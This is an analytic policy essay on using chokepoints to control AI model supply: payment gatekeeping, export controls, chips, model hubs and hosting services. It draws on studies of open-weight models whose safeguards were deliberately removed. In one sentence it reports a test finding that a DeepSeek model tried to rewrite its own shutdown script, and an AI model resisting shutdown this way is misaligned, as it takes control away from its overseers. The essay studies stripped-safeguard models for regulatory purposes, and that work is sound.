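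The hoverboard standard mattered because officials could seize scooters that didn't meet it. The turmeric traders had no mark, but contamination disappeared once inspectors began testing. India had a legal limit for lead but did little checking, and contamination remained common. New York had both a mark and inspectors, yet violations remained frequent, perhaps because uncertified batteries are cheaper and inspectors can visit each shop only occasionally. These cases differ too much for a strict comparison, but they suggest that checking can work without a mark and that a mark does little to stop determined cheats unless someone checks it.

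A certification mark on an AI model would be easy to check. A laboratory could publish a digital fingerprint of the exact file it tested, and anyone could confirm in seconds that a download matched. But fine-tuning or compressing a model changes the fingerprint, so the certificate would not cover most of what small actors publish unless someone tested each new version.

### Making online marketplaces responsible

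Inspectors can visit shops and wholesale markets, but much of the trade in unsafe goods has moved online, where a seller may have no premises in the buyer's country. Lawmakers in the United States and the EU have therefore made online marketplaces more responsible for unsafe goods sold through them. A large marketplace can afford to pay a penalty, identify the accounts that sold an item, and contact everyone who bought it.

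American law focuses on identifying sellers. Under the INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, a marketplace must collect and verify the identity, bank account and tax number of any outside seller that makes at least 200 sales worth $5,000 or more in total over a year. Sellers with revenue of $20,000 or more must also give buyers their name and contact details. The marketplace must suspend sellers that don't cooperate. In September 2025 the marketplace Temu agreed to pay $2 million to settle the first federal case under the act, which concerned missing seller information and an inadequate way to report suspicious activity.

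Marketplaces' duties for the goods themselves are less settled. In July 2024, CPSC ruled that Amazon was legally a distributor of products it stored and shipped for other sellers, and so was responsible for recalling them. The case involved more than 400,000 items, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm and hairdryers without protection against electric shock. CPSC ordered Amazon to notify buyers and offer refunds, and Amazon challenged the order in court in March 2025. The ruling concerns goods that pass through Amazon's warehouses, so it doesn't directly apply to marketplaces where sellers ship their own goods.

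The EU has gone further. Since February 2024, the Digital Services Act has required all but small marketplaces to obtain sellers' details before letting them trade, to check listings at random against official databases of dangerous products, and, on learning that a product was illegal, to warn its buyers. The General Product Safety Regulation, which took effect in December 2024, requires most consumer products to have a business based in the EU that is responsible for them. A marketplace must remove a dangerous listing within two working days of an official order. Authorities can also order it to remove identical listings, since a banned seller could otherwise relist the product under another name.

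Marketplaces will also face more lawsuits under new EU rules on defective products, which apply to goods sold from 9 December 2026. An injured customer will be able to claim damages from a marketplace if shoppers could reasonably think the marketplace itself was the seller and it fails to name a responsible business in the EU within a month of being asked.

There is little evidence of how marketplace rules affect safety. In July 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Temu had broken the Digital Services Act, after test purchases showed that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys and small electronics. The purchases show that unsafe goods were still easy to find more than a year after the act took full effect, but not whether they had become rarer. Hospitals and fire services seldom record where someone bought a faulty product, so it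 is hard to link changes in injuries to changes in marketplace rules.

The American and European duties also differ in what they can achieve. Verifying sellers' identities makes it harder for a banned seller to return and gives victims someone to sue, but the seller's toys may be just as dangerous. India's phone networks had the same limitation when they checked that a phone had a number but not that its battery was safe. Removing dangerous listings targets the product itself, but only after someone has found the danger. A seller who has lost an account can also still advertise on social media and send parcels directly to buyers.

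## When does control through an intermediary work?

A counterfeiter who loses an account on a marketplace can open a website instead, but still needs other companies to register the site's address, keep the site online and process customers' payments. Any of these companies could refuse. A gatekeeper is a third party that can prevent a violation by refusing its service or cooperation. If many sellers need the same service and only a few companies provide it, the service is a chokepoint.

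### Why penalize a third party?

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalize people who might have prevented a wrong but neither committed it nor gained most from it. Typical examples are the lawyers and accountants of companies that commit fraud.

Control through an intermediary is attractive when the wrongdoers are too poor to pay a fine or too hard to find. A large bank has a known address and plenty to lose, so the threat of a fine can make it act against a small firm that breaks the rules. When the bank closes the firm's account, the firm loses its income even if no agency ever learns the owner's name.

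Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists the four conditions that Kraakman set for penalizing a gatekeeper:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
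4. Legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people, such as honest clients who face extra checks. Reliability is often the hardest condition to meet online, because a seller can switch to another company within minutes.

Kraakman distinguished three jobs a gatekeeper might do. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing, a bouncer turns away customers who fail a simple test, and a chaperone monitors and influences a client over a long relationship. A bank that closes an illegal pharmacy's account acts as a bouncer and needs to know only what the pharmacy sells. Judging whether an AI developer has tested a model properly is closer to a chaperone's job, and few payment or hosting companies know their customers well enough to do it.

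Later writers turned from single gatekeepers to whole networks. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that a state with legal power over a network's central companies can use those companies to watch its rivals or cut them off from the network. For example, banks around the world send payment instructions through SWIFT, a company based in Belgium. In 2012 the EU required SWIFT to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks.

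Governments can also use chokepoints without passing a law. In 2012, after mass protests, American lawmakers dropped the Stop Online Piracy Act, which would have given copyright and trademark owners more power over websites. Tusikov's *Chokepoints* describes how a small group of corporations, with tacit government support, then put much of the bill into practice through informal agreements. *Revenue Chokepoints* explains that under these agreements, payment companies, such as Visa and PayPal, and advertising companies, such as Google, withdraw their services from websites that sell counterfeits.

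### Finding the scarce service

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the best chokepoint in the trade in medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software advertised by spam email. Over three months in 2010, they collected nearly a billion web addresses, most of them from spam. The spammers usually worked on commission for "affiliate programmes", businesses that designed the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. The researchers identified the programme behind each shop, then tried to buy something from each of the main programmes. Their Visa card issuer gave them the payment records for 76 orders, which showed where the money went.

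Only 13 banks had received these payments, and three of them served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam. The 95% figure is a share of advertising, not of sales. It also relies on the assumption that all the shops in a programme used the same bank, which was true of nearly all those the researchers tested.

Registration of domain names, the addresses of websites, was also fairly concentrated. One Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the names in the spam. But a seller could choose from about 900 accredited registrars, and a new name cost less than $1 in bulk. Server space was just as easy to replace. It started at around $30 a month, and criminals could buy access to a thousand hacked computers in Asia for $5 to $10.

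Banks were much harder to replace because a merchant's bank has to pay if customers demand refunds and the merchant has vanished. Many banks therefore refuse risky businesses, and the rest check them first. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that 10% of a risky merchant's revenue was commonly held back for 90 to 180 days. Levchenko and colleagues couldn't find any provider willing to open an account for a risky merchant in less than five days.

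Suppose, using invented figures, that an illegal shop takes in $10,000 a day, of which $2,000 is profit. If it loses its domain name, it can buy another for a dollar and reopen the same day. If it loses its bank and needs ten days to find a new one, it loses $20,000 in profit. It may also forfeit the 10% of revenue that the bank held back over the last 180 days, another $180,000.

Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the main study. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but the researchers saw only one new bank. This was good evidence that willing banks were scarce. It didn't yet show what would happen if someone put pressure on those banks, because few people had tried.

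### What happened when banks closed the accounts

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on risky merchants, and brand owners began to use the card networks against counterfeiters. A brand owner would buy something from a suspect website and report the purchase to the card network, which then traced the payment to the seller's bank and threatened to fine the bank if it didn't act.

McCoy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the spam study, followed 25 programmes that sold medicines and 15 that sold pirated software. They placed 429 successful orders over two years and learned the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, a merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

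The trade in pirated software nearly collapsed. Late in 2011, a major software company complained about all the programmes and pursued each new account they opened. One programme announced that it was closing while it looked for another bank. Someone wrote on a Russian-language forum that the sun was setting on the business, and a week later wrote that all the software programmes had closed. The complaints may not have been the only cause, because a Latvian bank that had served some of the programmes was caught up in a financial crisis at about the same time.

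Sellers of medicines coped better. The figures below show what happened the next time McCoy and colleagues ordered from a programme after one of its accounts had gone out of use:

| Account that went out of use | Number of accounts | Next order used the same bank | Next order used another bank | No further order succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
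| Medicines, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Sellers changed banks far more often after a complaint than after an account closed for another reason. But orders for medicines were no more likely to stop after a complaint than after another closure. Only software orders stopped more often after complaints, and the numbers there are small. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to the persistence of the complaints, which were less comprehensive for medicines. The medicine trade was also larger, more profitable and more sophisticated than the software trade.

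Sellers found several ways round the complaints. Two software programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, because only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand. Some pharmacies tried to keep out test buyers by asking new customers for identity documents, but this also drove away real customers, and one affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Other pharmacies disguised their sales with false payment labels, such as groceries. The share of medicine payments with a false label rose from about one in ten in 2010 to about seven in ten by mid-2012.

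Brand owners therefore had to keep making test purchases and filing complaints. In a later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy said that payment companies working with counterfeiters had begun to share blacklists of suspected test buyers.

### Sellers who came back

The results were less encouraging for "booters", websites that let customers knock someone offline by flooding their connection with traffic. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and many customers are teenagers who want to win an online game.

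*Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) followed 23 of these services while researchers reported their PayPal accounts to the company. The share of services that could take PayPal payments on a typical day fell from 70–80% before the reports began in 2014 to 10–30% afterwards. Seven services closed, and most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin. The alternatives seem to have attracted fewer customers, since many services kept opening new PayPal accounts even though they lost money each time PayPal froze one. The study had no comparison group, and some of the seven might have closed anyway.

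*Understanding eWhoring* (2019) found a similar shift in a fraud that relies on sexual images. When PayPal closed fraudsters' accounts, some switched to Amazon gift cards, which they thought Amazon checked less carefully. Yet PayPal remained one of their most popular payment methods because they shared advice on avoiding detection.

Police have tried to close booters by seizing their domain names, with little lasting success. After the FBI seized 15 in December 2018, one booter was attracting heavy traffic at a new address within three days, according to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019). Its owner had registered the new name six months earlier and kept it in reserve. Customers could log in with their old passwords.

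*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger operation that began in December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domain names and took half of the working booters offline. More than half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day. Police seized another 13 names in May 2023, and all of those booters came back, typically within two days. The sites that returned had 80–90% fewer visitors than before.

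Despite that fall in visitors, the number of attacks soon recovered. The first wave of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, the second had almost no effect, and neither made a difference for longer than about six weeks. Many customers had probably moved to other booters. The operation may have had some slower effects, since Vu and colleagues also found that users felt less safe and that some operators left the market.

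Pressure can also break up a chokepoint. In 2016, the largest hacking forum banned advertisements for booters and closed the section where people discussed them. The trade then spread across many channels on the messaging services Discord and Telegram, leaving no central site to close.

An intermediary can sometimes achieve more by carrying a warning than by refusing service. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks elsewhere continued to rise. The advertisements cost a few thousand pounds, but their effect faded soon after they stopped.

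### Five questions about a chokepoint

These cases suggest five questions to ask before relying on a chokepoint:

1. How few companies provide the service?
2. How much money, time and custom does a violator lose by replacing it?
3. Can the provider see the violation?
4. Does the provider have a reason to act?
5. How much lawful activity would suffer as well?

The banks did well on the first two questions but needed help with the third. A bank can see that a merchant sells medicines, but not that the medicines are fake, so brand owners had to buy the goods and report them. A payment company would have the same problem with AI. It might know that a customer sells a medical-notes app, but not whether the customer has tested it.

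Banks also had a financial reason to tolerate risky merchants. According to McCoy and colleagues, these merchants might pay their payment providers 10% or more of each sale, while low-risk shops paid less than 2%. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) describes the same conflict of interest for lawyers, accountants and investment banks who are supposed to watch their own clients. The threat of fines gave the card banks a reason to act that outweighed the fees from keeping a merchant.

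Badly designed liability rules can discourage a company from looking for violations. In 1991 an American court ruled that CompuServe, an early online service, was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter because it had no reason to know of the defamation. In 1995 another court held Prodigy, a rival service, to a stricter standard because it screened its users' messages. An online service could therefore reduce its legal risk by screening less. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the following year.

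One remedy is to require gatekeepers to report their suspicions to a regulator and to protect those that do from being sued. Tuch supports a proposal of this kind, modelled on anti-money-laundering rules, but finds the protection hard to get right. Reporting is just another burden if the protection is too narrow, but a gatekeeper can report a suspicion and then stop checking if it is too broad.

Too strong a threat causes the opposite problem, in which companies turn away lawful customers. Suppose a payment company earns $50 a year from a small customer and would pay $10,000 if that customer turned out to be breaking the law. Closing the account makes financial sense once the chance of a violation exceeds 50 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5%. At that level of suspicion, the company would close 199 lawful accounts for each unlawful one. Large customers bring in more money, so this danger falls mainly on small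 ones. Wu warns of the same effect on speech in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, where companies that fear liability may remove a great deal of lawful material.

Some violators don't need an intermediary. Zittrain noted in 2006 that the newest file-sharing programs often had no central service to shut down. He expected regulators to turn to software developers instead, and perhaps to ask them for programs that the developers could recall or change after installation. The publisher of an AI model's weights can't recall or change the copies that other people hold. Someone who modifies a model and gives it away doesn't need a bank, although they do need somewhere to share it.

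### Should private companies enforce the rules?

The power to cut off payments can close a fake pharmacy, but it can also come close to silencing a publisher that a government dislikes. In 2010, without a court order, Visa, MasterCard and other payment companies stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American military documents. *Internet Payment Blockades* (2015) reports that WikiLeaks lost 95% of its revenue, according to its founder, Julian Assange.

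A publisher can challenge a government ban in court, but may have nothing to challenge when companies act under an informal agreement. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, discusses one such agreement on payments to websites accused of infringement. The government produced no documents about the negotiations in response to a freedom of information request. Because the agreement was voluntary, no court would rule on what it meant. The digital rights group EFF objects that payment companies rely on automated systems, unpublished policies and blacklists. CDT's *Shielding the Messengers* (2012) argues that the threat of liability makes companies less willing to host other people's material, which harms innovation and free expression.

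Thompson (2015), in *Beyond Gatekeeping*, replies that intermediaries will always make such decisions, whether or not they have a legal duty to. Leaving them alone therefore doesn't protect anyone from their power. Thompson would require them to consider each case carefully and give them some protection when they make honest mistakes. *The New Gatekeepers* argues, on more practical grounds, that companies that inspect and punish their business partners can greatly help regulators with few resources. It too warns that a badly designed system would give those companies power without accountability.

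Thompson is right that intermediaries already have this power, but that is a better argument for publishing the rules than for informal pressure. A law could require a company to name the rule a customer has broken, give its evidence, and allow an appeal to someone independent. These protections matter especially for small developers, who may depend on a single payment account and can't afford a long lawsuit.

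Fair procedures take time, though, and payment enforcement works partly because it is fast. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks could refuse certain card payments to any foreign bank known to serve spammers. A few test purchases would be enough to update the list, so it could change faster than the sellers could open new accounts. But this would also block payments to honest merchants at the same bank. A regulator could keep most of the speed by freezing individual accounts at once and hearing appeals within days. A wrongly accused firm would still lose several days' income, so it would need compensation.

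## Where can the supply of AI models be controlled?

Illegal pharmacies could replace almost everything except their banks. A small AI developer also relies on other companies: one to publish a base model, another to sell or rent out chips, a hub to share the files, and often a host to run the finished model for customers. Any of them might serve as a chokepoint. The banks stood out on five questions: how few providers there are, how hard they are to replace, whether they can see a violation, whether they have a reason to act, and how much lawful activity would suffer. For AI, the answers differ from one kind of supplier to another.

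### Release of base models

The base models that small actors modify most come from a few companies. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, catalogued 12,360 uploads to Hugging Face connected with the deliberate removal of safeguards. By a rough calculation from its figures, more than three-quarters of them are based on four families of models: Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and the French company Mistral AI's models. Few developers make the most capable open-weight models, too. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems.

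Governments can find these companies and threaten them with serious losses, and this can work quickly. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to withdraw two hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the Commerce Department required a licence to export the models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. The department had withdrawn the order by 6 July, when *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026), a trade bulletin from an agency in Shenzhen, listed the withdrawal among the week's news.

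This worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights. The order could not have reached copies that other people held, and American export law generally doesn't apply to published software and technology. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the rule excluded models with public weights. The government dropped the rule that May, before most of it took effect.

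China's proposed export controls make a similar exception. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of exports that are banned or need a licence. The commerce ministry's notice (商务部, 2026) excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers.

The ministries asked for comments by 15 November, but one part of the notice took effect immediately. Until the new list is final, a company must register before it sells any of these technologies abroad, licenses them for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The company must tell the commerce ministry who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose, and the expected price.

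*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in a Chinese news magazine, gives the proposed thresholds for large models. A model's core technology would need a licence if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Other entries cover models of any size trained on sensitive Chinese data. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The restriction would hardly affect these three models, because their developers have already published the weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it would get no such exemption.

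谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report for the state news agency Xinhua that future open releases would go through the licensing system, but that the commerce ministry promises to approve them almost automatically. The ministry's spokesperson also said that foreigners could keep using restricted models through websites, apps and APIs, which let other software send requests to a hosted model. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. These rules are almost the reverse of what a safety regulator would want, because a hosted model is the easiest kind to correct or withdraw and a published one is the hardest.

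Safety is only part of the proposal's purpose. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as an attempt to limit transfers of tools that China considers vital to national security and to its competition with the United States. The ministry also said that some of the technologies, such as AI that writes malicious code, could do great harm if criminals or other non-state groups obtained them, and it proposes to ban their export.

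The registration system has not yet held back any known release. DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week of the notice, according to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. However, officials now hear about a release beforehand and can refuse it.

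Whether they will use that chance depends on what they think China gains from openness. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. But publication has brought those companies attention, investors and talent, and it puts pressure on their American rivals' prices. A shortage of chips also makes it hard for the companies to serve every user themselves. Webster thinks the balance could shift if open-weight models became a serious cyber threat to China's own interests.

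### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek announced its own conditions for future releases. It will decide separately whether to offer a model as a hosted service and whether to publish its weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company will compare each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the AI itself. The conditions become stricter as the model becomes more capable in any of these areas:

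| New model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing its weights |
|---|---|
| Below the best open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety tests |
| At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the best hosted models | Further risk analysis, strict countermeasures and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| At least equal to the best hosted models | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the company's "red lines" |

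DeepSeek will run these tests without the filters on its hosted service, because users who download the weights don't get those filters. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters, compared with 12% with them. The unfiltered model is still trained to refuse some requests. A small actor may remove that training, so a more realistic test would use a version without it.

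The lowest tier reasonably assumes that a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already public, but the threshold rises each time a more capable model is released. Suppose that the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability, the best hosted model scores 80, and DeepSeek's committee approves a model that scores 65. Every company with the same policy can now publish a model that scores 64 after ordinary tests, and its committee may approve one that scores 70. The best public model keeps getting more dangerous, even though no single release looks like a large step. One careless company could also raise the threshold for all the others.

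The red lines are supposed to stop this process before it goes too far, but DeepSeek's own committee judges how close a model has come to them. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts when necessary. 刘 doubts that companies in a highly competitive industry will always keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. The example of the auditors in Gujarat, whom the polluters chose and paid, is a good reason to share that doubt.

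### Why one country's refusal is not enough

A small actor needs only one willing supplier. In the first quarter of 2024, Chinese base models accounted for 1% of new uploads in 10a Labs' data. Their share reached 55% by the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes the change mainly to the wide use of Qwen, not to loyalty to Chinese models. If modifiers can switch this easily, they would probably switch again after one country stopped its companies from publishing models.

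Control over releases therefore depends on a handful of firms, and on the American and Chinese governments acting at about the same time, before model weights are published. France matters too, as long as Mistral's models remain popular. Stopping new releases today would leave every existing open-weight model in circulation, and falling training costs would eventually let smaller developers catch up.

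Stopping releases would also affect a great deal of lawful work. The 12,360 uploads equal only about 0.6% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face. That certainly undercounts the harmful ones, but most people who modify open-weight models, including the makers of the medical-notes app, are doing nothing wrong. Withholding only models with a specific dangerous ability, such as real help with biological weapons, would affect them much less.

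### Chips and cloud computing

Governments can also restrict the chips that developers use. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Developers can get around an export rule by renting chips in another country and using them over the internet, so a government that wants to prevent this has to control remote use as well. Chip controls can slow the supply of open-weight base models by limiting who gets computing power, but they don't regulate how safe the models are.

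Such rules affect small actors much less, because they use so little computing power. Consider a model with 70 billion parameters. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for training. Suppose that the upstream developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, and that a small firm then fine-tunes it by going through 5,000 medical notes of 2,000 tokens each, three times over. If a data-centre chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $3 an hour to rent, the figures are roughly:

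| Task | Operations | Time on one chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million hours | $13 million |
| Fine-tuning it | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9 hours | $26 |
| Writing a reply of 1,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | A third of a second | $0.0003 |

Real costs are higher, because a model of this size must be spread over several chips and seldom keeps them fully busy. But these corrections are far too small to close the gap, since training takes 500,000 times as much computation as fine-tuning. To finish the training in three months, a developer needs about 2,000 chips, which is hard to hide from whoever supplies them. The fine-tuning run looks much like the work of a student or a film studio. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, such as the one in China's proposal, equals about eight million of these fine-tuning runs.

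Cloud providers could find out who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Such checks could help the police trace someone who had fine-tuned a model for fraud on a rented chip, but only after somebody had noticed the fraud. The provider sees only a name, a payment and some hours of use. To learn more, it would have to look at its customers' data, and customers such as hospitals and law firms would have good reason to object.

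Many small actors don't need a cloud provider to run AI models. About 41% of the uploads that 10a Labs catalogued have between three and eight billion parameters, a size that runs on laptops and home graphics cards. People already own these machines, so they could still run every small model now in circulation even if all chip sales stopped.

The largest open-weight models, which are also the most dangerous, are harder to run than smaller ones. Webster notes that the most capable can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A single user needs less than a company that serves thousands. A compressed Kimi K3 would just fit into the memory of a server with eight B200 chips, which many small actors could afford to rent for a day. Most small actors can't run these models without renting hardware, so cloud providers can check their identity first, at least until ordinary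 computers improve or smaller models become as capable.

### What happens after someone removes the safeguards

Once a modified model exists, other people have to be able to find and run it. The study by 10a Labs covers this step in the most detail. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and reviewed everything 15 prolific accounts had published. They then used the language model GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, they found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 repackaged copies. The remaining uploads were mostly blends of several models.

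The people who produce original models tend not to be the ones who repackage them. The researchers counted at least 1,055 accounts that produced original models and at least 1,011 that repackaged them, and only 24% of the producers did both. Most producers (61%) published a single model. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies and the largest alone making 36%. That account automates much of its work and takes requests from the public, which have led to about 3,000 discussions.

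Production grew quickly after a free tool that appeared in November 2025 made it much easier to remove safeguards. Producers published about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Removing one producer's models therefore achieves less than it used to, because a newcomer can replace them without much skill.

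10a Labs concludes that the supply of models is most concentrated at the redistribution stage, so acting against a few redistributors would affect a large share of it. It argues that taking down an original model does little because copies survive under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites.

However, the study offers little evidence that copies outlive removals. The second-largest redistributor, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. They write that its models still exist as copies elsewhere, which is very likely true of many of them, but they didn't measure how many survived or whether people downloaded fewer of them. Comparing downloads before and after the disappearance would have given the study its most useful result. The researchers also don't explain whether Hugging Face closed the account or the owner left.

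The other figures are uncertain too. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The counts measure uploads, not distinct models or users, and they leave out private exchanges and other hubs, such as China's ModelScope. The true number of modified models is probably higher, and some of those counted may be harmless.

### Is a redistributor hard to replace?

Redistributors are easy to replace, even though only a few are large. In the spam study, one company had registered a large share of the domain names, but it was a poor chokepoint because sellers could easily switch to another registrar. Redistributors are more like that company than like the banks. Compressing a model takes free software and far less computation than training one, and more than a thousand accounts already do it. If the hub closed the three largest accounts, their users could turn to others or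 learn to compress models themselves.

Production is also fairly concentrated. One producer published 192 original models, from which other accounts made about 1,800 copies. That is 22% of all the copies in the data, and more than any redistributor except the largest has made. An earlier study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that the top 5% of producers made 60% of the models without safeguards. A hub that wanted to focus on a few accounts could therefore find good targets among both producers and redistributors.

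Closing the largest accounts could still reduce casual use. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, the software-sharing site, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend models without safeguards. It classified 25% as openly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. People created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before the new tool increased the supply of models, and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with a single command.

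This suggests that convenience matters more to app developers than the number of models on offer. The only evidence is timing, and many other things changed in AI during 2025. But if this is right, even a modest inconvenience would put off some people, though not someone determined enough to spend an evening compressing a model.

### The hubs themselves

Redistributors rely on a much smaller number of hubs to host their files. Hugging Face is the main hub, and Ollama is another. Of the applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Hugging Face and Ollama could therefore make most of these models harder to find. They can delete a file, block its fingerprint so that nobody can upload an identical copy, and apply the same rule to every account.

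Hubs can also detect models without safeguards well for now, because uploaders advertise them that way. But 30% of the results in the keyword search were irrelevant, so a hub that deleted everything the search found would have removed more than 5,000 uploads by mistake. And if hubs began to enforce a ban seriously, uploaders could stop using the telltale words, much as the pharmacies disguised their card payments as groceries. Hubs would then have to test the models. Software could do most of this by sending each new model a standard set of dangerous requests. But security researchers sometimes have good reasons to publish a model that answers such requests.

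A hub is easy to replace when the files are small. At an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte, sending a 4-gigabyte model to 1,000 people costs $200, which a hobbyist could pay. Sending them the 1,400-gigabyte Kimi K3 would cost $70,000. File-sharing networks avoid most of this expense because the people who download a file also pass it on to others. In 2023, about a week after Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, someone spread them through one of these networks. If the hubs removed a model, determined users could therefore still get it, but their sources would be slower and less convenient, and they would have more trouble telling whether a file was genuine.

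Redistributors and hubs also handle many ordinary models. One of the three largest redistributors has converted more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of them appear in the data as copies of models without safeguards. Closing its account would remove those 364 along with over 25,000 others. Deleting individual files is slower but does much less damage.

### Companies that run models for others

Many people who use AI models never download one. They open an app or send requests to a company that runs the model for them. A government could bar these companies from offering any model it hasn't approved, without restricting downloads.

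China already has a system of this kind. Since August 2023, companies have had to register many generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration of China announced that it had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Another 105 products had gone through a simpler local procedure because they used an already registered model. The local procedure spares many small developers the full process, but it works best when they use the approved model unchanged. The rules don't cover companies that use a model only internally. They also operate in a country where, as Webster points out, people pass several identity checks to get online and reach a large audience.

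American proposals have focused on a model's country of origin. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would keep AI from China and other rival states out of federal agencies. Such bans may protect government data, but a model's origin is a poor guide to whether it has safeguards. In the 10a Labs study, 57% of the uploads came from Western base models. A list based on safety tests would address the problem more directly, though someone would have to test many models and keep the list up to date.

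A ban on unapproved models could reach a business such as Venice.ai, which offers 144 models through its own service. Some are mainstream, and several are sold as uncensored, including one priced at $0.20 per million input tokens. Venice.ai commissioned one of the uncensored models from a well-known producer of models without safeguards. The company has a brand, paying customers and a public price list, so a regulator wouldn't need to search for the violation. If it had to withdraw a model, every app that relied on Venice.ai for that model would lose access at once.

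But other people had already made 73 repackaged copies of that commissioned model, and the ban wouldn't affect them. It also wouldn't affect most of the GitHub applications that use Ollama, because the model usually runs on the user's own machine. People could still use foreign hosts unless the government blocked them. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights.

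Companies that break the ban in secret would be harder to catch. An app developer could use a forbidden model and tell customers it was a different one, and licence changes and missing documentation already make a model's origins hard to trace. An inspector could buy access and test the app's answers, as the researchers did when they bought from illegal pharmacies. Such tests would reveal missing safeguards more reliably than they would identify the base model, which is another reason to base the rule on safety instead of origin.

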